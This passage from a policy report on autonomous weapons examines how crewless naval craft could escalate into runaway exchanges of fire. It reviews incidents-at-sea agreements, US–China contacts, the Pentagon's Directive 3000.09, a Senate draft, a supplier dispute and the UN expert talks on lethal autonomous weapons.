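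That reply still leaves the enemy with a smaller advantage, which may be worth $10,000. If its ships are about to withdraw or land troops, pausing an attack on them for a minute could matter more than sinking one crewless boat. A supervisor could approve the attack individually, but an enemy who plans carefully would jam the radio at the same time. If the same decoys tripped the breakers on every boat in the area, the whole force would lose its ability to attack at once, much as trading firms withdrew from the market together in 2010. Giving the boats different limits would make this harder.

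A ship restricted to self-defence can also run out of interceptors. If it has 20 and uses one against each missile, an enemy launcher firing two missiles a minute will exhaust them in ten minutes. The ship can't attack the launcher until somebody allows it to. Ten minutes is far more than a supervisor needs in the toy model, so the restriction is tolerable if people take over during the pause. If nobody can contact the ship, it needs a prior order to leave or a fallback permission to attack the launcher, and that permission could restart the exchange.

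The hardest part is defining self-defence in terms that software can check. A narrow rule would allow fire only at objects in flight towards the boat. If the breaker had already tripped, this rule would have blocked the warning burst in the earlier example, where A mistook B's swerve around a floating net for an attack run. But crewless boats can carry explosives and ram their targets, and the narrow rule would prevent A from firing at one that was attacking it. A wider rule might allow fire at any vessel that is within 300 metres and closing. An explosive boat travelling at 20 metres a second covers that distance in 15 seconds, which gives the gun time to stop it. But if B swerves around the net at 250 metres, the wider rule lets A fire on it again.

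## What rules could rival states agree for encounters between their machines?

In the last example, boat A fires on boat B because B swerves around a net 250 metres away. That would be much less likely if both navies had agreed that their crewless boats stay a kilometre apart, or that a boat avoiding an obstacle flashes a particular light. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step between rival states that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Navies have had such agreements for crewed ships since the Cold War, and most proposals for machines start from them.

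### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other on the high seas. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a short list of practical rules. Ships must keep well clear of each other and announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. Crews must not aim guns at a passing ship to simulate an attack or shine searchlights at its bridge, and pilots must not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side must also give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

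After a collision, the navies exchange information through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Delegations also meet every year to review incidents, so one navy can complain to the other without starting a public quarrel between governments.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. Relations were already improving when the two sides signed, which could explain part of the early success. But the navies kept meeting after relations worsened around 1980, so they evidently found the agreement useful.

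The annual meetings would lead to different remedies for machines. An admiral can reprimand a captain who sails too close, and other captains may then keep their distance. If software steers the boat, the navy has to update it. An update could correct a whole fleet in a day, but it could also give every boat the same new fault.

### The rules between the United States and China

In 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which commits their officers to regular talks about safety at sea and in the air. In 2014, the navies of the Western Pacific adopted the non-binding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which gives crews shared radio phrases and signals and lists actions to avoid, such as pointing a fire-control radar at another ship. That same year, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed their own rules of behaviour for encounters,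 and they added a supplement on aircraft in 2015.

At maritime security talks in Hawaii in November 2025, US and Chinese officers discussed "typical cases" of encounters to help front-line crews behave more safely, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In its statement on the meeting, the Chinese navy also criticised American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.

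These rules have a weaker record than the Soviet agreement. In 2001, three years after the consultative agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The fighter pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan island, where China detained the crew, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. CNAS also cites several occasions when Chinese warships risked a collision by coming too close to American ones, despite the 2014 rules.

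Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer who also led the CNAS study, offers one explanation in *Uncrewed but Confident*. He thinks Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk of an accident to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, the two countries disagree about whether encounters should be safe, and better-worded rules would not resolve that disagreement.

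### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed into the water. Before the collision, the Russians had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. Russia denied any contact, but the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera.

Shugart writes that the Russian actions would have violated the 1972 agreement "if the aircraft had been crewed". The agreement defines aircraft as manned military craft, so it did not protect the Reaper.

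The American and Chinese rules of 2014 have a similar gap. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* traces their definition of a military vessel to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship needs a crew subject to military discipline. The ban on boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels may therefore not protect a crewless boat. Under the rules, commanders should not shine a laser at the other side's personnel, but no equivalent rule covers blinding a drone boat's camera or jamming its control link. The general regulations on collisions at sea require a lookout, and regulators would have to decide whether a camera counts as one.

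CNAS thinks a wider definition probably wouldn't have saved the Reaper, because a state can break such an agreement if it wants to. That is convincing if the pilots had orders to force the drone down. But if one of them only misjudged a close pass, a clear rule against flying in front of drones might have kept him further away.

The case shows a gap in the law on uncrewed craft, but it provides little evidence of how an autonomous weapon would react to the same treatment, because the Reaper had a remote pilot and did not respond with force.

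### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a successor to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules of the road for autonomous craft, mainly at sea and in the air. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult each other through military channels and set up a hotline for incidents. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would need to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

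Their other precedent is prize law, the rules that European states developed from the 12th century onwards for capturing ships in wartime. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack the enemy) spent long periods out of contact with home, so governments agreed beforehand which ships their captains could attack, how ships should identify themselves and what would happen to captured crews. An autonomous boat without a radio link is in much the same position.

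Horowitz and Scharre would ideally like rules that harm the states that break them. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight on instead of surrendering. By contrast, submarines in the First World War could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and navies abandoned the rule for unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule on keeping a distance is likely to last only as long as following it puts states at little disadvantage.

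A state could also announce a rule by itself, such as a "shoot-second" posture, under which its autonomous craft return fire but never fire first. If every state did this and every sensor worked perfectly, no exchange could begin. But if each of two boats wrongly detected incoming fire in one encounter out of 1,000, an exchange would start in about two encounters out of 1,000, and the reply rules would determine whether it grew. The posture would still have prevented A's warning burst at the swerving boat, since nobody had fired at A. It would not help A against a boat packed with explosives trying to ram it.

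Lauren Kahn made the case again two years later in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), with more emphasis on what happens after an accident. Governments have no established procedure for working out who is accountable when a machine makes a fatal mistake, or for backing down. She thought it was the right time for rules because the technology was mature enough for military use but still open to influence. The spread of drones since 2023 makes the need more obvious, but it also gives armed forces more equipment and habits to change.

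### What a machine would have to do

The 2024 CNAS study turns the idea into measures that the United States could adopt in stages. The United States could first declare, preferably with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed craft. It could then negotiate small amendments with China that extend the rules to both sides' uncrewed craft, and later a fuller agreement. That agreement would include radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft, and promises not to blind the navigation sensors of uncrewed craft or arm such craft with nuclear weapons.

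Machines could signal with lights, painted marks or radio broadcasts. The most useful signal may be one showing that nobody controls the craft any more, which Shugart proposes. Merchant ships already use a similar signal, showing two red lights, one above the other, when they can't manoeuvre. But a crewless boat can only give the signal if it detects the loss of control, and an enemy might fake the signal to bring an armed boat closer.

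A signal that shows a weapon's level of autonomy is harder to design. The Phalanx gun looks the same in every mode, so the light would have to change with the mode. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as no signal. An honest signal may also put the sender's equipment at risk, since a rival may see a good opportunity to seize a boat if its light shows that no person is supervising it.

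The existing agreements mostly tell crews to keep a safe distance and let them judge what that is, but a rule for software must specify the distance. Two boats heading straight for each other at 20 metres a second each close at 40 metres a second, so a gap of 500 metres gives them 12.5 seconds. A human supervisor who needs a minute to act would require a gap of 2.4 km, almost half the width of a strait five kilometres across.

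A rival could also exploit a boat that always keeps its distance. The rival could send three boats towards it in a line and drive it out of disputed water without firing a shot. Giving one boat the right of way would help. Under the ordinary collision regulations, when two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right gives way. Engineers could program that rule into a patrol boat.

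States could instead keep weapons out of the most dangerous places. Horowitz and Scharre suggest declaring some areas off-limits to autonomous systems, but concede that the riskiest areas are the ones that rival states both claim. A government might think that withdrawing its boats would weaken its claim. Shugart proposes a milder version, in which both sides define types of area where uncrewed craft go unarmed and announce specific areas during a crisis. The boats could then stay and support the claim, although a navy may be reluctant to disarm them just as tension rises.

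States also need to agree who is responsible for each machine. CNAS points out that several countries may own the same model, and that a contractor may operate a craft for a navy, as Saildrone did for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. An agreement could require each craft to broadcast an identity number and make the state that registered it responsible for its actions, whether a person or a program was steering. Other states would then know where to direct a complaint, but the agreement would not settle who within the responsible state was to blame, which matters to Kahn's argument about accountability.

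The 1972 agreement offers a reasonable model for reporting, with quick contact after an incident and a calmer review later. The first report could give only the boat's number, its position, whether it has stopped firing and whether a person ordered the attack. In the case of the patrol boats, a message from A's navy that its software had misread a swerve might stop B's government from treating the burst as deliberate, but only if B's government believed the message.

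### The exercise set in 2030

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested the measures in a tabletop exercise. Founders Pledge, a charity that had given $100,000 towards the project, describes the scenario. In 2030, China holds live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides have many autonomous craft in the area. The organisers split the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would develop, depending on which measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

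Shugart reports that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed craft could help to keep the peace. Each side could show resolve by sending, harassing or even destroying machines without killing anybody, which gives leaders a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government that finds this useful has a reason to drop rules that restrain its machines. The idea fits the milder responses to lost drones in Lin-Greenberg's games, although low-stakes provocations may also become more common.

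Participants nevertheless thought the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused or cheated. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Predictable American craft would also remove one source of confusion, making accidents less likely even if Chinese craft were unpredictable. This finding is the more persuasive of the two, mainly because the argument for it does not depend on the exercise.

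It was a single exercise with invited experts, most of whom presumably already cared about the problem, so it can suggest how the measures might fail but not how often. Founders Pledge quotes one participant who believed people had spent more hours that day on such measures for uncrewed craft than in all the time before, which suggests the measures had barely been tested.

The proposed CNAS measures include an escape clause for crises. Either side may exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needs. This makes signing easier, but the rules could stop applying when they matter most. If a state has to announce the exemption, though, it also warns its rival to keep further away.

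### American and Chinese contacts in autumn 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Three days later, the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had given no starting date for the channel. The two sides also had not settled which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

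Officials and experts give mostly civilian examples. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the channel to deal with agents that break into computer systems. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. That step would be easier for weapons, because armed forces already own the machines and the data, but they would be more reluctant to share what they know.

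The dialogue's next session was due by November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also expected Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). These statements of intent do not establish that officials held a session that month. The declaration that China, Russia and the United States issued in Shenzhen on 19 November promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI, according to the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

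The two defence departments have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, calls this the group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. The fourth is almost certainly right, as the Pentagon and the Chinese military had already held a meeting of the group by video in October 2020. The retelling probably dropped a qualifier, because UA.News later describes the November talks as the first since the two governments agreed in September to speed up a memorandum on crisis communication.

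The maritime consultations took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to Global Times, officers reviewed how both sides had followed the bilateral rules of behaviour over the year and chose topics for 2027. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* names the Code for Unplanned Encounters as the rules under review, but Global Times bases its account on the Chinese navy's statement.

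None of the public accounts mentions autonomous weapons, though some of the contacts could take them up more easily than others:

| Contact | Main subject | Could it deal with autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Serious AI incidents | Yes, if both sides count a weapon's error as an AI incident |
| AI dialogue | Risks, testing and human control | Yes, but as a general topic |
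| Crisis communication group | Fast contact between defence departments | Yes, after an incident |
| Maritime consultations | Encounters between ships and aircraft | Yes, if the two sides amend the definitions |

The maritime consultations look like the best place to start, because the officers there already discuss who came too close to whom. But the incident channel has a useful precedent. In 2013, the United States and Russia gave their nuclear risk reduction centres the additional task of communicating about cyber incidents (War on the Rocks, 2026). Washington and Beijing could extend a channel that they set up for civilian AI to cover weapons.

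All these contacts also depend on both sides wanting to talk. China suspended the maritime consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. Shugart thinks China regards such links as a reward for good behaviour, while the United States regards them as most useful when relations are worst.

### Checking software from the outside

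Even a well-drafted agreement raises the question of how each side would check the other's compliance. A remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which an observer on another ship cannot see. CNAS therefore separates what rivals can check from what they cannot:

| Subject of a rule | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and movement | Yes, if its sensors can detect the craft |
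| Lights and markings | Yes, by eye or camera |
| Broadcast identity and position | Yes, by comparing them with radar |
| Whether the craft carries weapons | Sometimes, by visual inspection |
| Number of craft in an area | Hardly, because small craft are easy to hide |
| Remote or autonomous control | Hardly |
| Programmed response to an attack | Hardly |

The last row is a problem for the shoot-second posture, which is a promise about how the boat will respond when it believes it is under attack. A rival could watch hundreds of peaceful encounters without learning what that response is, and an update could change it overnight.

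A rival might provoke an uncrewed boat to find out how its software responds, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". This risk is one reason to ban mock attacks on uncrewed craft as well as crewed ones.

Inspecting the code would be a more direct check, but a rival navy would learn how to defeat the weapons. China is also wary of verification in general. CNAS describes a Chinese view that inspections favour the stronger side and that trust must come before verification, whereas Western governments tend to use verification to build trust. Still, some Chinese officers are interested in confidence-building measures for military AI. Horowitz and Scharre cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel who recommended such measures in 2020 and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

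### Tamper-proof records of human control

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested checking the records of each attack instead of the code. They made the proposal in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), for a treaty under which a human would have to control every attack. In outline, it works like this:

1. During an attack, the control station and the weapon record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and what the weapon did.
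2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a different hash.
3. The state promptly gives the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the state shows inspectors the record.
5. The inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches the one they received at the time, nobody has altered the record since.

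The method is attractive because a state reveals secrets about only the few attacks that inspectors examine. Random checks could also deter cheating. If 5% of a state's attacks had no human decision behind them and the records showed this, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such attack about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

However, a matching hash proves only that the record has not changed, and the record could have been false from the start. A state could write software that presses the "approve" button and produces a convincing record of a human doing so. It could also fail to register an attack, and inspectors would notice only if they learned of the attack from somebody else. Sealed recorders that sign their own data would make forgery harder, but a state that wanted to cheat would still build the rest of the weapon and could feed the recorder false data.

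A genuine record may be just as unhelpful. It can show that an operator pressed a button after two seconds, but not whether they looked at the target. Under a broad advance authorisation, a person may have made the decision hours before the attack. In a heavy raid with poor communications, the weapon may also destroy itself before it can send its half of the record.

The method seems more useful for explaining accidents than for enforcing a ban. If A's navy sent the hash of the boat's log to a neutral body within minutes of the warning burst, it could later show B's navy the misread swerve and prove that it had not invented the explanation afterwards. A state has good reason to keep honest records for that purpose, because it wants its rival to believe them. B's navy would still have to consider whether the log was false from the start, but faking a log within minutes is much harder than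 doing so over several weeks.

### The case against such rules, and the reply

Sceptics can point to many agreements that failed under pressure. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but their soldiers still fought deadly clashes there in 2020. In 2023, the year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. CNAS warns that one side may even treat a violation as a reason to escalate, and that the negotiations themselves can use up trust.

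A further objection is that hotlines and annual meetings of naval officers are too slow to stop an exchange of fire between machines that runs out of control within a minute. Governments might also point to a new agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and put off building circuit breakers into their own weapons.

The most useful rules take effect before anybody fires. If a boat must stay a kilometre away and signal its turns, the other side's software has fewer movements to misread, and the boat's own software can follow those rules at machine speed. States can also check compliance without inspecting the code. Horowitz and Scharre stress that outward behaviour remains observable even when the program is hidden, so a radar track can show whether a boat kept its distance, regardless of whether a person or software was steering.

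Agreements can also help when states only partly comply with them. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with fists and clubs in 2020, and CNAS thinks the two countries' agreements may have prevented more deaths by keeping firearms out of the fight. War on the Rocks adds that a departure from agreed behaviour can give early warning. If a rival's boats have kept a kilometre away for two years and then come within 200 metres, the other navy learns that something has changed, although it cannot tell from the distance alone whether the cause is a new order or a faulty update.

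## What do national rules and the UN talks require?

Most of the rules that governments have written for autonomous weapons apply to each weapon by itself. They cover how engineers test it, who approves it and what it may attack. A rule that two boats stay a kilometre apart, by contrast, governs an encounter between machines. In the case of the two patrol boats, testing boat A more thoroughly might prevent it from mistaking boat B's swerve for an attack. If it still made that mistake, limiting the exchange of fire would require another measure, such as a cap on shots or an agreement with B's navy.

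### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive is a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon's leadership can rewrite it without asking Congress. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never defines the phrase.

The directive's limits on time and area would do little to restrain the two boats. In the toy model, the runaway exchange takes a minute and stays inside the patrol area, so A could fire more than 1,000 shots without exceeding either limit.

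The directive's testing rules come closest to addressing interaction. Engineers have to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and testers would probably think of those. A rival boat that returns 1.2 shots for each one it receives is not taking a countermeasure in this sense, because it is not making A's weapon malfunction. Testers may simulate such an opponent, and a demanding reviewer could insist on it, but the text does not clearly require it.

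These rules are meant to make unintended engagements rare and limit the damage they do. A's first burst may count as one, if its commander did not want it to fire at boats that swerve. But once B shoots back, A's commander probably wants A to defend itself, so every later shot hits an intended target. A minute of runaway fire could therefore contain only one unintended engagement. A generous reader could count the rest of the exchange among that engagement's consequences, which engineers must also minimise, but the directive does not mention escalation among them.

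The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, although distance and limited ammunition slow exchanges least in cyberspace. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, such as the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese cargo ship. Other Pentagon policies may cover both.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Before formal development, many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Each time, the officials verify seven points, including human judgement, test plans or results, and a legal review. None of the 14 points mentions escalation or encounters with other autonomous weapons.

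An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The list does not include connecting two approved weapons. Linking an interceptor to a gun might change the algorithms or the mission enough to require a new review, but someone would have to recognize that the change was substantial.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review altogether:

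- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, from sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers

The supervised weapons may attack only equipment, not people. The exemption for uncrewed vessels matters most here because it could cover the gun on patrol boat A. The exemption for crewed ships is limited to intercepting attacks, but the one for uncrewed vessels has no such wording. It could therefore cover firing at the boat that launched a missile as well as at the missile, and firing at the boat is what makes the exchange grow in the toy model. So the weapon most likely to get into a runaway exchange may be exempt from the highest level of review.

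The gun may not qualify, because a supervised weapon must let an operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the operator needs a minute to intervene and the machines respond to each other every two seconds, the gun probably fails that condition. Officials have to document why a weapon is exempt, so the outcome depends on whether whoever writes the document considers an opponent that shoots back. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

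Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review under the original 2012 directive (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps few weapons needed a review, or the armed services avoided designs that would have triggered one. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made a vague process usable, with a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits.

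The working group could still help address interactions between weapons. It includes lawyers, testers and officers from the Joint Staff, and it advises on every weapon that goes to senior review. Its members would be in a good position to notice that two weapons under separate review will share airspace, provided neither weapon is exempt.

### The presidential memorandum and the targeting doctrine

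On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's growing capabilities, AP reports. In his memorandum, he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but also called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed in early September. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

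The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. Officials approved the new doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed it in June, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It says American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because war is getting faster and rivals are making progress with AI.

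The competitive pressure that Robert Work described is now part of doctrine. The passages that Bloomberg quotes cite a rival's fast machines as a reason to build fast machines, but they don't address what happens when the two sides' machines interact. The doctrine does warn against relying too heavily on AI, and it holds commanders responsible for the timing and effects of attacks.

The doctrine also suggests that AI could compare target data from several platforms to check whether information is true. This could reduce errors within a force, unless the platforms share a false track, as the Patriot batteries may have done in 2003.

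A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That seems to conflict with the doctrine's plans and with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, although the official may not have counted the gun's older software as AI. The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon, so a new design still has to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09.

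### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September could take charge of how American machines work together. The services now buy and run many of their drones separately. The command could give all the drones the same identification signal, method of sharing out targets and response to a lost link.

The founders of the Autonomous Warfare Command have so far prioritized scale and cost. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. The mission statement it quotes does not mention accidents between machines or escalation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently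 unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also moved to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones.

The 30 November memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law, but according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under an existing statute if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though its special budget powers may need legislation. The second account is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent, the re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and senators could use the hearing to ask who is responsible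 for preventing accidents between machines.

### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could put some of these duties into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft endorses autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also sets out what human judgement requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon must have a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control, and it must give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected its targets.

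Manual control is a poor fail-safe when a machine has lost its radio link or its operator has six seconds to act. The records would be more useful because they could help A's navy explain the mistaken burst to B's government.

The draft would also write the senior review into law, so a later secretary could not abolish it alone. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. If the cut goes through, the office is unlikely to add simulated encounters between independently built machines to its ordinary tests.

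The most valuable proposal for governing interaction is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To show how likely a runaway exchange is, the repository would also have to include uneventful encounters, because ten near misses in 100 encounters are much more alarming than ten in 100,000. It should include cases where every machine worked as designed. Otherwise, an operator might not report an exchange between two boats that both followed their reply rules.

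The draft had probably not become law by the end of November. In October, National Law Review described the same bill's related provision for a robotics command as "Senate-only". In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would pass no legislation for the command.

### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can try to limit how they use it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP. Hegseth replied that the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues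 that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons, while Hegseth's position leaves the decision with an elected government. A supplier's limit would have only a narrow effect on how autonomous weapons interact, because it covers one company's models, the armed forces can buy from another supplier, and a weapon such as the Phalanx does not need a language model.

### China, Russia, Britain and NATO

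Other governments have published less detail. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Commentators usually read the paper to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, so a working stop button would make it acceptable. On that reading, the two patrol boats would be acceptable even if nobody could reach the button in time.

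Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate told a Geneva meeting in September 2026 that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that lack meaningful human involvement suited to the context. This promise is somewhat firmer than the American one, but it also does not specify how much involvement is required.

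NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles. One of them, governability, closely follows the Pentagon's principle that people must be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. NATO's technical standards, which already cover identification friend or foe (IFF), may matter more. Allied machines will share airspace, and common standards could stop them from shooting each other down, as an American Patriot battery did to a British Tornado in 2003. No comparable body sets standards for machines on opposing sides.

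### The experts' text in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023, the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty.

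The experts met for 30 days over three years. Their draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during it. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.

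The draft and the American directive overlap, but each has parts that the other lacks:

| Requirement | American directive | Experts' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on number of engagements | No | Yes |
| Way to deactivate the weapon | Yes | Yes, or self-destruction or self-deactivation |
| Tests against an adaptive enemy | Yes | Only "realistic simulations" |
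| Analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour | Yes, for each weapon | No |
| Measures against automation bias | Only through general training and design rules | Yes |
| Rule on encounters between autonomous weapons | No | No |

The limit on engagements comes closest to a cap on escalation. But A could fire 1,400 shots at B and use only one of its permitted engagements. The limit also seems to apply to each weapon rather than to a whole flotilla.

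The experts adopted a final text on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported two days later that the text was not yet public. It may not match the December draft closely. Austria complained to the UN meeting in September that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the final version still covered human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

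He also said, according to an automatic transcript from the UN, that the experts define an autonomous weapon by what it can do rather than what its designers built it for. A drone that can select its own targets therefore counts as autonomous even if its maker sells it as a tool for pilots. As under the American directive, a weapon that attacks only a particular formation chosen by people does not count.

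Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate told the UN session that the text created no new obligations and should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty. She added that it did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. It is reasonable for a navy that fears missiles to want autonomous self-protection, but this is also the function that would lead two crewless boats to exchange fire, so the limits would have to define it narrowly.

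### The mandate of November 2026

In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts 163 states that support that call, according to Anews. That is about 84% of the UN's members, but the Assembly's disarmament resolutions are not binding, and in the Geneva talks one state can block an agreement however many others support it.

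The convention's review conference met there in November and ended on the 21st. The states agreed that the experts should work for another two years. Some delegations objected to saying that the experts would "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on "develop", as its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

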